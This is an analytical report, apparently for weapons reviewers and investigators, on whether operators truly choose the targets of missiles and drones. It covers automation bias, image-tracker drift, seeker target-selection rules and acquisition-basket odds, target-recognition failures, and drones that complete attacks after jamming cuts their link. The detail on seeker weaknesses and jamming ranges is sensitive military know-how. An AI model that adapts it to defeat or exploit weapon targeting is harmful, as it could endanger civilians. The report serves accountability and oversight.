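As the cues became less reliable, participants accepted more of the false ones and spent less time searching. The effect was stronger for distant objects, which are harder to check. Compared with people whose software only failed to mark some tanks, these participants were twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank and more than four times as likely to miss a real one.

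Both groups reported similar levels of trust in the software. An operator's statement after a strike that they "didn't just trust the box" is therefore weak evidence, even if it is sincere.

Experiments with soldiers have had more mixed results. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 40 soldiers in virtual reality used camouflage patterns to decide whether an approaching soldier was a friend or an enemy. The software highlighted the approaching soldier and, wrongly, about a third of the civilians. The highlighting had no clear effect on friend-or-foe errors. But it appeared on the approaching soldier whichever side he was on, so it didn't indicate whether he was a friend or an enemy, and the researchers had told participants to ignore highlighted civilians.

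A cue that hints at whether a figure is hostile can influence the operator's decision. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* describes a test in which 28 soldiers used a detector that was sometimes more likely to mark hostile figures and sometimes more likely to mark friendly ones. The detector helped them find people, especially at night, but its bias shifted their judgement about who was hostile. A reviewer should ask whether a box on the screen means "something is here" or "this is an enemy", and whether crews understand it that way.

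#### Time pressure

People often rely more on automation when they have less time. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants used an automated aid to detect targets in a simulated drone task. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

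Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, cites one study that found more reliance under time pressure and another that found less, and suggests that the task or context may explain the difference. The West Point experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because its shorter time limit came with harder pictures.

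Reviewers therefore have no published figure for how much worse a crew's judgement becomes when it has five seconds instead of thirty. The armed force has to measure this with its own crews, at the pace they will face in combat.

#### When confirming counts as choosing

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air-defence systems, proposes three conditions for real human control over a targeting decision. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, understand the situation, and be able to examine the machine's decision critically instead of over-trusting it.

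In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) objects to focusing on the last moments of a strike. He argues that people control autonomous weapons by designing them, giving them missions, and deciding when and where to use them. This is a good argument about who is responsible for an attack, but people can make all of those decisions without choosing a particular truck, as they do in an area search.

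An operator who clicks "accept" has not always chosen the target. One operator might watch a truck for ten minutes and see men load a mortar into it before the software draws a box around it. That operator has chosen the truck, and would probably have attacked it without the software. Another might be shown a new box every few seconds, each around a vehicle four pixels wide, and know nothing else about any of the vehicles. An operator who accepts one of these boxes authorises an attack on an object that the software chose.

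Most real cases fall between these two. A practical test is whether the operator had a reason to attack this object that didn't come from the software's suggestion, and a realistic chance to say no. That reason may come from the picture, if the picture was good enough and the operator had time to study it.

The time between the suggestion and the click is useful evidence of how carefully the operator examined the target. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) reports an experiment in which wrong cues reduced accuracy with all three types of display. The loss was smaller with one of them, an icon, apparently because people took longer and examined the object more thoroughly before confirming it. Careful examination is very unlikely when an operator confirms after only half a second, though a long pause doesn't prove that the operator was thinking.

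Reviewers can also test the crew directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of how often a wrong suggestion makes someone abandon a correct judgement. To apply it, testers would have crews judge a set of images unaided, then show them the same kinds of images with software suggestions, some deliberately wrong. Some of the wrong suggestions should mark civilian vehicles as targets. If crews accept most of the wrong suggestions, their confirmation of a target in combat is poor evidence that they chose it, whatever the manual requires.

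### Did the weapon stay on the object?

Suppose the operator saw the truck clearly and chose it. The second assumption is that the seeker followed that truck to impact. With an imaging seeker, this depends on an image tracker, software that stores a small piece of the picture around the marked object, looks for a match in each new frame, and passes the match's position to the guidance system.

There are several ways to find the match:

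- **Template matching** slides the stored piece across the new frame and scores each position by how closely the patterns of light and dark agree. The highest score becomes the object's new position.
- **Correlation filters** develop this idea. The software computes a filter that responds strongly to the object and weakly to its surroundings, and usually adjusts it as the video continues.
- **Learned trackers** use a neural network trained on large numbers of videos. The network compares more abstract features than raw brightness, so it copes better when the object turns or the light changes.

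All of these methods search for the closest match to the stored reference, so two identical trucks can score equally well, as they can with a target profile.

#### How a tracker slips

A tracker can drift gradually. As a missile approaches a vehicle, the vehicle grows in the picture and may turn, so the software has to keep refreshing its reference. If the tracking box is slightly off-centre, the new reference includes a little of the road or a nearby wall. The next refresh may include more, and over hundreds of frames the box can slide off the vehicle altogether. Refreshing less often reduces this risk, but the software may then lose the vehicle when its appearance changes.

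A tracker can also jump to another object. When two similar vehicles pass close together, both produce high scores, and the box may follow the wrong one. Designers reduce this risk by using the object's recent movement to predict where it should be. This works less well when the vehicles move in the same direction at the same speed, as in a convoy.

Sometimes the tracker loses the object completely, for example when the object passes behind a building. Many trackers then predict its path for a short time, search a wider area, and resume tracking the best match that scores above a set threshold. That match may be the original truck or another that came out from behind the building first.

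A lock that the seeker regains in flight should be classified as a new lock made after launch, even if the log records the whole engagement as lock-on before launch (LOBL). The investigator should test it as one and check what else was in the area the seeker searched. Trackers on small attack drones can fail in the same ways.

#### Javelin

An example is Javelin, an American shoulder-launched, fire-and-forget anti-tank missile with a heat-sensing seeker that produces an image. The gunner finds the target through the sight in the launch unit, then switches to the picture from the missile's seeker. He places an adjustable frame around the target, and the seeker locks on before he fires. After launch, he can't redirect the missile.

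The original seeker has a grid of 64 by 64 detectors, so its picture has only 4,096 pixels. The tracker compares the part of the picture the gunner framed with each new image and updates this reference as it goes. It needs these updates because in top-attack mode the missile climbs and then dives onto the target, and a tank that the gunner framed from the front looks very different from above.

Javelin provides unusually direct evidence of human choice, since a person has to put a frame around one object. But the gunner may identify the target in one picture and mark it in another. For example, he might recognise the left-hand vehicle of a pair through the launch unit's sight, then frame the right-hand one in the coarser seeker image, and so designate a vehicle he never identified. An investigator should ask for both pictures, if the equipment saved them, or at least for an account of how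 the gunner matched one to the other.

If a missile's lock shifts in flight from the tank the gunner marked to the tank beside it, and the missile destroys that second tank, testers may count a hit. The reviewer should ask for results that count only hits on the object the gunner marked.

#### How often do trackers fail?

Manufacturers seldom publish how often a missile's tracker slips off its target. Computer-vision benchmarks offer some public evidence, though mostly from ordinary video. LaSOT, one of the best known, contains 1,400 videos averaging more than 2,500 frames each. In some of them, the object leaves the picture and comes back. A tracker's score is how much its box overlaps the correct one, averaged over the video. In 2024, one version of LoRAT, a learned tracker, scored 0.742 out of 1.

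A tracker could get this score by drawing a slightly misplaced box in every frame, which would hardly affect a missile. It could also get it by following the object perfectly for three-quarters of the video and then following something else, which would be a serious failure. The score therefore doesn't show that the tracker failed 26% of the time.

The VOT challenge, an annual competition for trackers, long used a more relevant measure. It counted a failure whenever the tracker's box no longer overlapped the object at all, then restarted the tracker on the correct object. A fire-and-forget missile's tracker isn't restarted, so even one failure may determine what the missile hits.

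The length of the flight matters too. If a tracker had a 1% chance of slipping in each second of flight, the chance of at least one slip would be about 3% over three seconds and about 14% over fifteen. Real failure rates vary, rising when vehicles cross or pass behind cover. A reviewer therefore shouldn't accept results from short shots as evidence for long ones, or results from an empty range as evidence for a busy street.

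### Reading a lock-on-before-launch record

A LOBL record proves that the seeker was tracking something when the crew fired. Anything further depends on what else investigators have.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time of lock and time of release | The seeker had a lock at release | What it was tracking, and who marked it |
| Image with the operator's mark on it | A person marked that object | Whether the picture was clear enough to tell what it was |
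| "Accept" command for a software suggestion | A person allowed the attack on that object | Whether they had their own reason to attack it |
| Log with no loss of lock | The tracker kept finding a good match | Whether it drifted or jumped to something else |
| Seeker video up to impact | Which object the missile followed | Why the operator chose it |

The fourth row is easy to misread because a tracker that moves smoothly from one truck to another may never register a loss. The log can then show one unbroken lock even though the tracker followed two vehicles. Video can reveal the switch, which a "track maintained" entry in the log does not show.

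Investigators should also avoid reducing these findings to "the operator selected the target". In the pixel example, a more accurate finding might read: "The operator marked the vehicle that the missile hit, at a distance where the picture was good enough to detect a vehicle but probably not to recognise its type." If someone on the ground had already told the operator what the vehicle was, the finding should include that, because the choice would then rest on that person's view of the vehicle and on whether the operator marked the right one.

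## Testing a lock made after launch

When a crew fires at a ship over the horizon, their choice determines what the missile hits only if the seeker locks on to that ship. A reviewer can estimate how likely that is before anyone fires the weapon, and an investigator can do the same for a single attack.

The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) gives two conditions for a weapon to find a moving target again. The target has to be inside the area the seeker covers, and the seeker has to find it before mistaking something else for it. Estimating how likely this is therefore requires the size of the area where the target could be, the number of other objects in it, and the rule the seeker uses to pick one.

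### How large an area the target could be in

In the simplest estimate, the target could be anywhere in a circle around its last reported position. The radius of the circle is:

R = e + vt

Here e is the error in the reported position, v is the ship's speed and t is the time from the last sighting until the seeker switches on. That includes the time people take to pass on the report, get permission to fire and prepare the missile, plus the flight time. A U.S. Naval Institute article on over-the-horizon targeting (1985) uses the same sum for a drone sent to look for a ship. The radius of the drone's search circle is 100 miles plus the ship's estimated speed multiplied by the age of the data.

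The sum assumes that nobody knows which way the ship went. If the crew also has its course and speed, they can aim at a predicted position, and what matters is the error in the prediction. Engineers usually combine independent errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. Suppose the typical errors, measured along each axis of the map, are 1 km in the reported position, 2 knots in the ship's velocity and 0.2 km in the missile's navigation. After ten minutes the velocity error has grown to about 0.6 km, and the combined error is:

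√(1² + 0.6² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.2 km

This is a typical error. About one time in twenty, the ship will be more than 2.9 km from the predicted point, and it may be much further away if it turns after the sighting.

Navigation error shifts the centre of the search. The error is usually small when the missile has satellite navigation, but it grows during the flight if the missile relies on its own motion sensors.

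The seeker's field of view and range then determine how much of the area falls inside its acquisition basket. A wide view takes in more vessels that nobody chose, but a narrow one may leave out the chosen ship, in which case anything the seeker locks onto is the wrong object.

### A worked example

These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real missile. A ship steams at 20 knots in an unknown direction, and the firing crew knows its last position to within 1 km. Other vessels are scattered at random, with an average of one per 100 square kilometres. The seeker searches the whole circle in which the ship could be.

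In ten minutes the ship can travel 6.2 km, so the circle has a radius of 7.2 km and an area of about 162 square kilometres. On average it holds 1.6 other vessels, so the chance that it holds none is e^-1.6, or about 20%.

Now suppose the seeker picks at random among all the vessels present. With one other vessel in the circle, it takes the right ship half the time, and with two others, a third of the time. Averaging over every possible number of others gives:

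P(right ship) = (1 - e^-m) / m

| Time since last sighting | Radius | Other vessels expected (m) | Chance of no others | Chance of taking the right ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2.2 km | 0.16 | 85% | 93% |
| 5 minutes | 4.1 km | 0.52 | 59% | 78% |
| 10 minutes | 7.2 km | 1.6 | 20% | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 13.3 km | 5.6 | Under 1% | 18% |

After two minutes, the crew's choice very probably determines which ship the missile locks onto. After ten minutes, it determines this only half the time, even though the crew chose just as carefully.

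The answer depends heavily on how crowded the sea is. *An Analytical High Value Target Acquisition Model* (Becker, 1986), a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the example of eight escorts spread over a circle with a radius of 12 nautical miles around a warship. That is about 0.005 vessels per square kilometre, half the density assumed here. In a sea lane ten times as crowded as the table assumes, the two-minute figure would fall from 93% to about 50%.

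#### Where the model fails

Ships follow sea lanes, wait outside ports and fish in groups, so their positions aren't random. Becker modelled a warship's escorts as randomly scattered, but acknowledged that the assumption might seem better suited to merchant ships in a sea lane. Even there, it leaves out clusters.

An average can mislead when ships cluster. Suppose half of all attacks take place in empty water and half where vessels are twice as dense as in the example. The average density is unchanged, but the average chance of taking the right ship after ten minutes rises from 50% to 65%, because it combines 100% in empty water with 30% in crowded water. A manufacturer could truthfully quote the 65% without disclosing the 30%, so the reviewer needs the figure for the places where civilian ships sail.

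The model also treats the target as equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, but a ship that runs straight at full speed will be near the edge, and one that hardly moves will be near the centre. This makes no difference if the seeker picks at random, but real seekers follow rules, some of which depend on position.

### How a seeker picks among candidates

Becker describes an older planning tool, the "Bernoulli Trials" model, in which a missile that gets through the defences is equally likely to target any ship present. This is a reasonable starting point when the reviewer doesn't know how the seeker chooses a target. Actual designs may use one or more of the following rules.

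| Rule | What the seeker takes | When it takes the wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| First found | The first acceptable object the search reaches | Another vessel lies earlier on the search path |
| Strongest return | The object with the largest echo or the most heat | A large merchant ship is near a smaller warship |
| Nearest the predicted point | The object closest to where the target should be | The target has turned, or the report was wrong |
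| Best match to a profile | The object most like the stored description | A similar vessel is present, or the target looks unfamiliar |

Becker's own model uses the first-found rule. The seeker examines objects from nearest to farthest and takes the target only if it hasn't already accepted something else. The chance of reaching the target is e^-(λAp), where λ is the density of other vessels, A is the area the seeker sweeps before it gets to the target, and p is the chance that it accepts a wrong vessel it has detected.

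Suppose the seeker sweeps 80 square kilometres before it reaches the ship, with the same density of vessels as in the example. If it accepts any vessel, it reaches the right ship 45% of the time. If it rejects 70% of the other vessels, the figure rises to 79%. The direction of approach also matters, because a ferry that is in front of the target when the seeker approaches from the south is behind it when the seeker approaches from the north. A test that always uses the same approach can miss a serious problem.

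The strongest-return rule favours large objects, whatever they are. Becker notes that a seeker may detect an aircraft carrier across a wider strip of sea than a destroyer because the carrier is bigger. For the same reason, it may also detect a tanker across a wider strip than a destroyer.

The reliability of choosing the object nearest the predicted point depends on how accurate the prediction is. If the ship is equally likely to be anywhere in the ten-minute circle, the rule does no better than picking at random, because any other vessel is just as likely to be near the centre. If the ship ran straight at full speed in an unknown direction, the rule picks the right ship about 30% of the time. If the crew knew the ship's course and speed, with the typical error of 1.2 km calculated earlier, it picks the right ship about 92% of the time.

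Firing several missiles may not average out these errors. Becker assumes that all the missiles in a salvo, which have identical search settings and arrive close together, detect the same set of ships. If they also apply the same fixed rule, they may all choose the same wrong ship.

The reviewer should ask the manufacturer for the full rule for selecting a target, including the order in which the software applies its tests and what it does when two candidates score almost equally. "Selects the highest-priority target" isn't an adequate answer unless the manufacturer also explains how the software sets the priority.

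### What is known about anti-ship missiles

Anti-ship missiles are the best-documented weapons of this kind. In the RAND analysis *Air-launched missile attacks on ships*, Nyland (1979) treated every ship's identity as uncertain and found that this uncertainty limited a missile's ability to sink ships more than the defences against sea-skimming missiles did.

The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk from the 1980s shows the difficulty. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a history of the missile, the crew launched it in the general direction of the target. Some distance short of the target's expected position, the missile began to fly a winding path. It listened for enemy radar signals and used its own radar to lock onto a ship it had detected.

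The missile could fly several hundred miles at about three-quarters of the speed of sound. At that speed, it would take about half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles, and a 20-knot ship can move 18.5 km in that time. With the other assumptions of the worked example, the circle would contain about 12 other vessels, and a seeker that picked at random would find the right one about 8% of the time. Listening for radar would improve the odds only if the target warship had its radar on. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, this version was short-lived because the fleet at the time could not identify and target ships at such distances.

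The current American equivalent is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM). According to DOT&E's fiscal year 2024 report *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, it flies to an initial point by GPS and then uses its own sensors to locate and identify the target. The War Zone reports that the missile can also detect ships by their radio emissions, and that in the last phase an infrared camera in its nose searches for and categorises targets by itself.

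Accounts of LRASM's abilities go beyond what the published tests have shown. gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy*, an article in the shipping press, claims that the missile can sink a specific ship in a convoy or a busy shipping lane. In March 2024 the US Navy fired four LRASMs at a moving target at sea, and it fired another that July. DOT&E found that the missile could hit its target in the "benign" conditions of the tests, but that there was too little data to assess how well it would work in combat. It asked for more realistic firings and reserved its full assessment for a classified report.

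The Navy had already put this version into service in November 2023. The public evidence shows that LRASM can find and hit a ship, but not how often it selects the right ship when others are close by, which is the figure a reviewer needs.

### Target recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Automatic target recognition would make the number of ferries in the basket matter much less if it could reliably tell a frigate from a ferry, and a manufacturer may cite it in response to these problems. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition (2025)*, a survey of the field, lists coping with new types of target and unseen imaging conditions among the abilities such systems should have. Research systems have fallen short of this in recent tests.

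Most of this work uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture by combining echoes collected as the radar moves. *ATRNet-STAR (2025)* introduced a collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from a drone in five kinds of surroundings. The researchers trained ten recognition methods under one set of conditions and tested them under others. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

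| What changed between training and testing | Accuracy of the best method |
|---|---|
| Nothing important | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Steepness of the view (trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60°) | 43.1% |
| Surroundings (trained in open ground, tested among buildings and trees) | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% |

The best method was not the same in every row, so any single system would do worse overall than the table suggests.

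These failures may occur partly because the software is not recognising the vehicle at all. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested a modern network on MSTAR, an older set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and it scored 99.1%. When Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle, and retrained the network, it still scored 73.3% because it had learned to recognise the patch of ground where each vehicle was parked.

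On the newer collection, the same kind of network scored 96.8% in the surroundings where it had trained and 22.8% in new ones. Hiding the background raised the score in new surroundings to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of its errors. A reviewer can ask a manufacturer to repeat this check. If a seeker's software still "recognises" tanks in pictures with no tank in them, its accuracy on the test range is a poor guide to how it will perform elsewhere.

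Gaps in the target library cause a different error. Shaya trained networks on most vehicle types at the viewing angle used in the test, but left some types out at that angle. Where the nearest training angle was 45° away, accuracy on the missing types was 9%, compared with 22% when no type had images at the test angle. The network labeled about 90% of those images as a type it had been trained on at that angle. This shows that adding some vehicles to a library can make errors on the missing ones more likely. The network had no option to answer "unknown", so the result doesn't show what a seeker with that option would do.

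Ships present similar problems. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels in images from one satellite, then tested them on images from another. One classifier was right 64.5% of the time because it labelled almost everything as cargo. It recognised more than 99% of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing vessels. The reviewer should therefore ask for results for each class, above all for the civilian classes.

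None of these percentages is an error rate for a missile. The researchers used public images from drones and satellites, while a manufacturer may have much better data and may combine several sensors. But Sari points out that a weapon carries far less processing power than a headquarters can use. The studies do show that an accuracy figure from one set of conditions can't simply be applied to another.

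#### Accuracy also depends on what is in the area

Even a correct error rate can mislead a reviewer who ignores how many civilian objects are present. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that recognises 99% of the armoured vehicles it sees but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle.

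Suppose the drone's search area contains 5 armoured vehicles and 50 buses. On average, the drone will match about 5 armoured vehicles and 5 buses to its profile, so a match is as likely to be a bus as an armoured vehicle. With 5 buses instead of 50, about nine in ten of the same software's matches will be correct. Trumbull suggests using such a weapon at night and keeping it away from schools, which reduces the danger without changing the software.

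### What narrows the risk, and what it costs

#### Updates in flight

Newer information about the target's position shrinks the circle. In the worked example, an update two minutes before the seeker switches on raises the chance of locking onto the right ship from 50% to 93%, if the new position is also accurate to 1 km.

The National Research Council calculated how often a weapon would need such reports to find a 40-knot target 90% of the time, with other objects about 900 metres apart on average. A simple seeker that could not tell the target from anything else needed a report every 30 seconds, accurate to about 150 metres and less than 2.5 seconds old. A better sensor that rejected 80% of wrong objects needed a report only every 75 seconds, and it could be up to 5 seconds old. In a military convoy, where vehicles may be 45 metres apart, the weapon would need either much more accurate reports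 or effective target recognition.

Updates require a data link and something that can keep watching the target, such as an aircraft, which may be in danger. They also create a new risk, because an update about the wrong ship will guide the missile accurately to that ship. The people or software sending the updates must therefore be sure that each report concerns the same ship.

Some links also let an operator choose a different target. DOT&E notes that crews can redirect the Block IV Tomahawk, a later land-attack version, to an alternate target in flight. An investigator needs the content of every message sent to the missile and the name of whoever approved each one, because the last message may have replaced the crew's original target.

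#### Switching the seeker on late

A seeker that stays off until it is close to the predicted point covers a smaller area and detects fewer other vessels, but the target may be outside that area. In the ten-minute example, if the seeker covers only 4 km from the centre of the circle instead of the full 7.2 km, it will miss a target that is farther out than 4 km.

| Result | Seeker sees the whole circle | Seeker sees only the inner 4 km |
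|---|---|---|
| Takes the right ship | 50% | 24% |
| Takes another vessel | 50% | 34% |
| Finds nothing | 0% | 42% |

With the narrower search, missiles hit fewer ships overall, including the chosen ones. Of the missiles that lock onto something, 42% lock onto the chosen ship, down from 50%. A manufacturer could present the drop in wrong hits as proof that the crew's choice had become more reliable, even though a lock would now be weaker evidence of that choice. Late switching works best when the prediction is good, which usually requires updates.

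#### Matching the target and its surroundings

A modest ability to recognise the target adds little. The National Research Council found that a simple seeker had to reject about 60% to 70% of wrong objects before it could operate with significantly fewer or less accurate reports.

A more ambitious method compares the whole scene. *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors*, a 2005 paper by Britton, Manchanda and Salmond from the British defence research company QinetiQ, argued that tight rules of engagement would change a seeker's job from "engage a valid target" to "engage the nominated target". In their design, the targeting network sends the weapon a map of the chosen vehicle and the objects around it, with their positions, sizes and likely errors. When the weapon arrives, its radar makes a second map, and software compares the two to work out which object is most probably the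 chosen vehicle.

The map might distinguish even two identical trucks if one is parked beside a fuel tanker and the other is not. This method comes closer than class recognition to identifying a particular object. The map is also useful evidence because it records which object somebody marked. Planners can also mark objects that the weapon must avoid.

The drawback is that the seeker must image the whole area before it selects anything, while keeping enough room to turn towards a target at the near edge. The map must also be recent, because the neighbours may move too. Britton and colleagues warn that an update sent too early gives the target time to leave the search area, and one sent too late reaches the weapon after it has flown past the target. Too many false detections also make the comparison less reliable.

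#### Aborting on doubt

A weapon can be set not to attack when no candidate matches well enough, or when two match almost equally. Some attacks on the right target will fail as a result. How much safer this makes the weapon depends on whether the software's measure of doubt rises when the weapon encounters something unfamiliar.

Awais and colleagues tested this by leaving one class of ship out of the training and checking whether measures of the software's uncertainty were higher for those ships than for ships from the classes it was trained on. A score of 100% means that a measure always separated the two groups, and 50% is no better than chance. With tankers left out, the best score was 88% on images from one satellite but only 58% on images from the other. One widely used method, which repeats the classification with parts of the network randomly switched off and checks how much the answers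 vary, scored close to 50% in almost every test.

The claim that the weapon aborts when its confidence is too low needs its own test. Testers should show the seeker civilian vessels that were not in its training data and count how often it aborts. They should also record who sets the confidence threshold below which it aborts. The National Research Council observed that how well a weapon must reject wrong objects can vary when hitting the target matters more than the risk of collateral damage. A commander who lowers the threshold for that reason accepts a greater chance that the missile will hit something nobody chose.

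### From the estimate to a limit on use

A formal review should use simulation instead of the simple formula. The reviewer can place vessels according to recorded traffic in the region, move the target realistically, apply the seeker's actual rule with its tested error rates, and repeat the attack thousands of times. The results should give separate figures for taking the chosen ship, taking another object and finding nothing, because "probability of hit" can combine the first two.

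US policy has its own test for acquisition baskets, but any armed force can turn these figures into a limit on how crews use the weapon. Under the worked example's assumptions, a force that wanted at least a 90% chance of locking on to the right ship would need the seeker to switch on within about two and a half minutes of the last sighting. Crews would need a fresh report for any longer delay.

An investigator usually has better information than the average shipping density. Radar recordings and the position signals that merchant ships transmit may show which vessels were in the basket. If the chosen ship was alone there, the missile very probably locked onto the ship the crew chose. If three other vessels were present and the seeker's rule is unknown, the investigator can't tell from the crew's firing record which of the four the missile would lock onto.

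## Assessing drones that home on a target without their operator

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it using live video from its camera. The pilot may search for ten minutes after take-off, mark a truck on the screen, and lose the radio link to enemy jamming five seconds later, leaving the drone to finish the attack. This is lock-on after launch (LOAL). The term also covers an attack in which the drone loses contact soon after take-off and its software finds a truck that nobody has seen.

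On some drones even the moment of launch is unclear. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes GOGOL-M, a Ukrainian "mothership" drone whose makers say it can deliver two FPV drones at a range of 300 kilometres. An investigator could count either the mothership's take-off or the smaller drone's release as the launch, but neither time would show who chose the target.

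A better dividing line is the last moment when a person could see the object and redirect the drone, because after that only the software can change what the drone attacks. The investigator should establish what people had picked by then. If they had picked only "trucks on this road", no person chose the truck that the drone attacked. If they had picked one particular truck, a person chose the target, but the investigator should still check that the drone stayed on it.

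### Finding the last moment

A pilot needs both a picture and control to redirect a drone, and may lose one before the other. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes a widely used targeting system called VGI-9. Once the pilot locks it onto a target, the drone steers itself. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the path slightly, for example to hit a weaker part of a tank. These adjustments may be too small to switch to another vehicle, so the pilot may be unable to redirect the drone after lock-on, even while still receiving the picture. A reviewer should ask whether the pilot can cancel the lock.

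The pilot's video may also be out of date. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a drone flying at 90 km/h covers 50 to 75 metres. With that delay, a pilot who sees a child run towards the truck in the last two seconds before impact is seeing what happened two to three seconds earlier.

The distance at which the link fails gives a rough estimate of how long the drone flew without human control. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. Links can also fail much further out if a jammer is stronger or a hill blocks the signal. The flight times in the table assume a drone speed of 90 km/h and a stationary vehicle.

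| Distance at which the link fails | Time to impact | How far a vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 12 seconds | 170 metres |
| 1 kilometre | 40 seconds | 560 metres |
| 2 kilometres | 80 seconds | 1.1 kilometres |

The main danger over 12 seconds is that the tracker switches to something nearby, but 80 seconds is long enough for the truck to pass several other trucks, go behind a building or stop beside a bus.

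This test works less well for fixed targets. If planners send a long-range drone to the coordinates of a refinery, they have chosen that refinery, even if nobody can contact the drone for the next five hours, because the same refinery will be there when the drone arrives. The last moment of control still helps show whether anyone could have called off the attack when circumstances changed. But as a way to find out who chose the target, it is most useful when the target can move or looks like other objects nearby.

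Neither an abort button nor the ability to redirect a drone proves that anyone chose its target. Investigators can use the test to identify which moment to examine, but they need evidence from that moment to show what the operator had picked.

### When the operator marks the object

Engineers call the software that flies the last part of the attack terminal guidance. In its simplest form, a person picks the object and the software only steers towards it. CSIS describes an attack with VGI-9 as follows:

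1. The pilot enters a PIN code to activate the targeting function, then flies towards the target area. The screen shows live video, with an enlarged view in one corner and readings of the signal strength.
2. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot can switch on a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area.
3. The pilot finds a target by eye and activates the lock.
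4. The drone steers itself to the selected point, whether or not the link survives.

An investigator shouldn't treat the first loss of signal as the end of human control, because the pilot may have regained the picture a minute later and chosen the target then.

A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100 and fits where an FPV drone's front camera usually goes. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot flipped one switch and a red square appeared around a moving truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another controlled the flight, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline.

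A New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes an attack of this kind in 2025. Two Ukrainian soldiers sent a drone called Bumblebee against a warehouse in Borysivka that Russian troops were using. The drone lost its connection on the way down, kept adjusting its own course and speed, and hit an outside wall. A person had clearly chosen the building, and video from a second drone showed the Bumblebee hitting it. It was unclear whether the attack harmed any soldiers.

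According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage published in January 2024 showed a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. If an operator had marked the vehicle, a human chose the target, but that choice didn't determine what the drone hit.

Public statements often leave out whether a person marked the target. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's account that drones in a 2025 attack used AI "to find and strike their targets when they lost signal". The software may only have completed attacks on particular aircraft the pilots had already marked, or it may have had to find aircraft after the drones lost contact, in which case it may have determined which one each drone hit. The word "find" fits either case, because even a tracker following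 a marked object has to find it again in every frame.

### When software proposes and the operator picks

Some drones use automatic target recognition to draw boxes around possible targets on the operator's screen. The operator picks one, and the drone follows it as if the operator had marked it by hand.

CSIS reports that ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap, can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, lock on from 1 kilometre away, and operate autonomously up to 3 kilometres away. A reviewer should ask what its software does after identifying a civilian car. It could exclude the car, or offer it as a target because soldiers also drive civilian cars.

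The box may appear before the operator can see what is inside it. Martyshchenko (2026), reporting for Radio Svoboda in October on how Ukrainian forces use AI, quoted a user who praised the software for detecting a target a kilometre away that a person might not see. With the camera from the earlier pixel example, a vehicle 2.3 metres across would span about two pixels at that distance. Even with a fourfold zoom, it would span about nine, giving the operator little better than an even chance of recognising its class.

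If the operator accepts a box around a vehicle at 1 kilometre without zooming in, and the link fails immediately, a person has authorised the attack but nobody has seen the vehicle well enough to tell what it is. If the link lasts until the drone is 300 metres away, the vehicle will span nearly 8 pixels. The operator then has about an even chance of recognising its class, and around 12 seconds to call off a mistaken attack if the system allows it. Accepting the box can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence that a human chose the target, depending on when the link failed and whether the operator had another reason to attack that vehicle.

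### When the drone searches by itself

In a search, people program the drone with a class of target and a route or area. The drone follows the route or searches the area while its software compares camera images with the target profile. When something matches closely enough, the drone attacks without anyone approving that target.

Most public evidence that drones in Ukraine have homed on targets without their operator comes from people involved in the war. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* reports a June 2026 claim by Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi that drones had attacked near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar with no operator involved. The article places these tests about two years earlier, during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, but that counteroffensive took place in 2023. An investigator would need a date, a flight record and video before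 treating the claim as established.

#### Recovered Russian drones

Recovered hardware is firmer evidence, though mostly of what a drone could do. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence revealed the parts of a Russian drone called the V2U. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025), it carried a camera sensor, a laser rangefinder and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition software. It also had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so a pilot could fly it by video.

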